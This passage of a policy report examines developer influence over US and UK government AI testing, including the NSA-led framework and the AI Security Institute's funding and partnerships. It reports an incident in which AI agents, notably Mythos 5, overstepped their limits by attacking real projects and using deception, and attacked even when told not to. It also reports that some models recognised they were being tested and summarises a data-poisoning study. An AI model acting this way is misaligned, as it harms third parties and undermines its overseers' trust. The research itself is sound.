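| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer that volunteers |
| Access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Main subject | National security and AI security | Cyber capabilities |
| Main decision-maker | CAISI, under the commerce secretary | NSA director, who decides which models are covered |
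| Publication | Some results public until June 2026 | Classified benchmark; officials share assessments "as appropriate" |

The companies most clearly succeeded in changing a government test plan while the administration was preparing this order. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, but cancelled it hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders had reportedly telephoned to object, according to *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), an article on AI and government contracts. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days.

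This evidence nearly meets the standard of proof described earlier and is stronger than the evidence about the hardware requirement dropped from China's generative AI standard, but it is incomplete. The accounts of the 90-day draft and the phone calls come from press reports, and no public record shows that a developer asked specifically for 30 days. Sacks was a former official, not a representative of a developer. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and officials may have shared that worry before anyone called.

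The change affects research as well as release dates, because testers with 30 days have less time to design new experiments, let agents work on long tasks or repeat a surprising result. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for tasks such as building the benchmark.

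The order also directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", so developers were supposed to help write the detailed rules. Within days, OpenAI promised to take part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also praised it. Tillipman thinks companies welcomed the order partly because they would help set its terms, and partly because cooperation is the best argument against a compulsory system.

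### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model evaluations while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models internally. No developer is known to have requested the pause. The week before the pause, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

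OpenAI's request does not prove that companies opposed the pause. A developer might want a well-funded tester that keeps its findings private, especially findings about the developer's own models. But the pause also stopped CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which were useful to American companies. The reasons for the pause were most likely internal to the government. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, while some other officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

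Some Republicans also objected. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that published results help companies and independent researchers build better tests, and cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek as a service to American businesses. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter.

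The order had already given CAISI's parent agency, NIST, a smaller role. The NSA director decides which models are covered, in consultation with other security and technology officials, and NIST is only one of the agencies consulted on the benchmark and the framework. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, because it has expertise in cyberattacks and secret information about who carries them out. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Tillipman accepts that the questions should stay secret but argues that the general method should be public. She proposes that CAISI publish common standards, that accredited outside testers apply them, and that the NSA's information on threats stay in a confidential annex.

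Her proposal would give companies, researchers and Congress something to comment on. Currently, developers can discuss with officials only as much of the benchmark as officials choose to share, and the order gives them no right to challenge a decision. Developers influenced how long the tests could last, but they have no guaranteed say in what the tests measure.

### The framework in practice

The order explicitly rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for AI models. Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner's (2026) article *The Many Open Questions* in the legal publication Lawfare.

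OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so officials were deciding on individual models without agreed rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy".

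Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of Trump. He argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. He acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

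The events support part of his argument, since the government stopped one company from offering its models and persuaded another to delay a launch. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI acted out of fear, because it had promised to cooperate before the export controls and had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model. Two cases in one summer also do not amount to a settled system, but a developer planning its next release would be unwise to assume that it could ignore a similar request.

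Government contracts add to the pressure. Earlier in 2026, in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products. A court temporarily blocked both measures. Tillipman expects agencies to favour suppliers that take part in the framework, first by scoring their bids higher and later perhaps by requiring participation. She bases this on federal rules for cloud services, which began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to the government.

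If she is right, the classified benchmark could influence private research as well as government testing. Developers would have a commercial reason to study the cyber capabilities that the NSA measures, but the framework would give them no comparable reason to study deception or loss of control. This effect is still a prediction, and companies already spend money on cybersecurity because their customers demand it.

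### Sixty pages withheld

The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British institute's access to American models.

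Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal basis for the two programmes. The government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

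The government's letter of 30 October included an index of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account on a small news site, describes two of them. One is a seven-page document of 31 July entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The other is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, after the cancelled ceremony but before Trump signed the final version.

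These two documents could reveal much of what is unknown about the companies' role. The May draft might show whether officials added the 30-day limit immediately after the phone calls or later, and what else they changed at the same time. The framework would show what developers accepted or obtained when they helped design it, especially if the government also released their comments. Participating developers presumably know the terms that apply to them, but independent researchers do not, and several senators have had to write to the administration to ask for the same information.

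## The United Kingdom: a government institute that works with developers without making them members

The AI Security Institute is part of the British civil service and does much of its research with its own staff. It has no company members, and Britain has no equivalent of the American consortium. But the institute depends on developers for access to their models before release.

### A research unit inside a ministry

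The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its website, it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to ministers. It does research and advises government, but it is not a regulator.

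The AI Security Institute's core budget is public money. DSIT allocated it £66 million for 2025/26, and the department's spending plans give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is a cut of about 9%, followed by a flat budget that inflation will erode. The institute's website still gives the £66 million figure, along with a technical staff of more than 100. Even so, Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg considers the institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

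With this money, the institute can build its own tests and keep the staff to run them. It also develops Inspect, the free evaluation software that Shanghai AI Laboratory used for its risk studies.

### Who decides what it studies

Ministers set the general mission. Ten days after announcing the new name, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That October, Lloyd (2025) gave a similar list in *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, and added risks from autonomous systems.

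Within that mission, the institute writes its own research agenda. The published agenda covers the risks that ministers name, as well as AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour and society's resilience as AI spreads. Much of it concerns remedies: safeguards against misuse, ways to control a model that may not be trustworthy, and alignment, which means getting a model to act reliably as its developers and users intend. The agenda also includes research on evaluation, such as how to bring out a model's full abilities in a test.

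The institute's publications are similarly broad. They include a study in the journal *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a paper on an automated way to defeat the safeguards of the best-defended models, and a comparison of how well open-weight and closed models can hack.

Companies have no vote on the agenda. The institute describes its advisory board as national security and machine learning leaders, and names Yoshua Bengio as an example. Nothing suggests that developers asked for the 2025 change of name or focus either. They are more likely to influence the agenda indirectly, by supplying models and data, because researchers tend to choose questions they have the models and data to answer.

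### Early access and memoranda

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test new models before release, and the arrangement is still voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing. Developers can fix weaknesses they learn about before launch, so the institute influences the companies through its findings.

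Anthropic, for example, gave the AI Security Institute an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute tested alongside two released Claude models. The institute published its main findings in November 2025, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later described the methods in detail. The results were encouraging for Anthropic, but the institute warned that its tests could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that attempted it only when confident of success.

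The access developers provide gives them some influence over what the institute can find out, even if they never ask it to drop a topic. Suppose Company X, the invented developer from earlier, provides its model ten days before launch, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden. The institute could check whether the safeguards resist common attacks, but it would have little time to test the model on long tasks and could not see why the model acted as it did.

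Some of these relationships are set out in written agreements. In December 2025 the institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which agreed to share models, data and ideas. The two planned to work together on monitoring a model's reasoning, AI's emotional effects on users, and its effects on the economy. DeepMind may have helped to choose the last two, since they are not closely related to the weapons and crime that Kyle emphasised. But the institute was already studying AI's influence on people and its wider effects on society, so it could have proposed both itself.

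The government has also signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, in February 2025, and OpenAI, in July 2025. These mostly cover economic growth and the use of AI in public services. Ministers therefore want investment and technology from the same companies whose models the institute tests, which could make them reluctant to offend those companies. No published test result is known to have changed for this reason.

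### Shared staff and joint papers

Several of the institute's leaders came from developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and in September 2026 the government also made her the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

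Former employees of developers bring ideas about which risks matter and how to measure them. They also know where a company's own tests are likely to be weak, which could make the institute a tougher examiner. The prospect of future jobs at developers may be a greater problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector. A researcher who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to antagonise it. This risk is common to such work, and there is no public evidence that anyone has softened a finding because of it.

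Joint papers are easier to trace. In October 2025 the institute published a study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a model, and that attacking larger models took no more documents than attacking smaller ones. Anthropic clearly helped shape this research, but the result was unwelcome for every company that trains models on internet text, including Anthropic.

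### Grants and company money

The institute also pays outside researchers. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as misuse and the protection of critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. No company is known to have contributed to the fund.

Companies do contribute to the larger Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from public, philanthropic and commercial partners. Individual grants can reach £1 million.

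| Company | Contribution to the Alignment Project |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | A partner from the launch; amount unclear |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million, announced in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | Joined in February 2026; amount unclear |

By February 2026 the project had £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects. The institute leads the selection, with advice from outside experts. One of these experts, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was on OpenAI's board when the project began. OpenAI said that its money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review and would not affect the selection.

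OpenAI's account is plausible, since the project existed for half a year before the company joined and already had its own review process. Donors can still affect a fund without choosing who gets the grants. OpenAI and Anthropic have long been interested in alignment research, and their money makes that part of the field larger than the institute could by itself. The institute might also hesitate to change the fund's direction if it thought a large donor would leave. More subtly, cloud credits favour projects that need a lot of computing.

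The institute's core budget limits this dependence. If every company left the Alignment Project, it would have fewer grants to award but could still pay its own researchers.

### An Anthropic model in the institute's own test

In 2026 the institute had to investigate a model from Anthropic, one of its closest partners, after an accident for which the institute was partly responsible. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used deception to get it accepted. The institute says this caused no harm.

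The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. Anthropic's first statement focused on the conditions of the test. The company said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It also promised its own investigation.

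The most charitable explanation for the model's conduct was that it mistook real people for simulated characters in the exercise. The AI Security Institute examined this explanation in a technical report, which it summarised on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers reconstructed the moment before the attack. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. In separate trials, they asked it whether the attack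 would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and against the rules, but it continued to attack in every trial, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

A simple mistake about the facts cannot explain these results, since the model could recognise the harm when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task. Of the models they tested, Mythos 5 most often gave clearly invalid reasons for believing that the target was simulated. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use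 such assistants.

Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, behaved better, but perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results. They also built 100 other simulated scenarios and found that similar behaviour occurred more widely.

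### How independent the investigation was

The findings are good evidence that the institute can criticise a partner. It named the model, rejected the explanation most favourable to Anthropic and reported that Mythos 5 performed worse than its competitors on an important measure.

Anthropic was nevertheless closely involved. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings, and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions. These terms concern access to the evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not mention Anthropic having a right to approve the report. No earlier draft is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's comments changed the text.

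Anthropic's tools and ideas also influenced the research. The institute simulated the internet with its own version of Petri, a testing tool Anthropic created, and cited Anthropic's earlier work on motivated reasoning. The researchers could read the full reasoning of every model and run all of them without the usual cybersecurity filters. Ordinary customers cannot normally do either, so the study depended on cooperation from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

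The institute also had its own reputation to protect. A report on why a model misbehaved draws attention away from the decision to leave the test connected to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues partly address this by stressing that test environments should prevent harm no matter how a model behaves, and the institute has described its security changes separately. It is also giving its transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, whose review could examine the conduct of both sides.

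Anthropic did not dispute the seriousness of the findings. In its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The episode therefore does not show what would happen if a developer rejected the institute's conclusions and threatened to end its access.

### When the institute loses access

The institute lost some of its early access during that investigation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 9 September Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

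| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Reports that Anthropic has withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had tested them |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed its position |
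| 12 October | The British government says that the institute is testing the latest models |

The American government's involvement is a better explanation than Anthropic punishing the institute for disclosing the July incident. The timing might suggest punishment, but the company kept working with the institute on the investigation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the later request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy may also have covered Mythos 5.1, although neither company has publicly confirmed this.

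The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the American developers could now share models early without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the White House request and the reversal, but the institute's exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests had become public two weeks earlier. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on another's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

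The institute did eventually study Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, since both appear in the October report. The delay mattered because, if the institute tests a model after launch, it cannot warn the developer about a dangerous weakness before the public gets access.

If a developer refuses access, the institute cannot fine it, delay the release or order it to hand over the model. The institute can still test publicly available models. It found that two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With a closed model, though, it would have to use the public version, usually with the safeguards on and without the full reasoning that the October investigation required.

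Parliament could change this by giving the institute legal powers. In a March 2025 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT minister Clark (2025) stated an ambition to legislate on the most powerful AI systems. Four months later, when asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

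The government has since become more willing to consider new laws. In October 2026 it said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It also said it would look at how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but the announcement included no plan to make developers submit models for testing.
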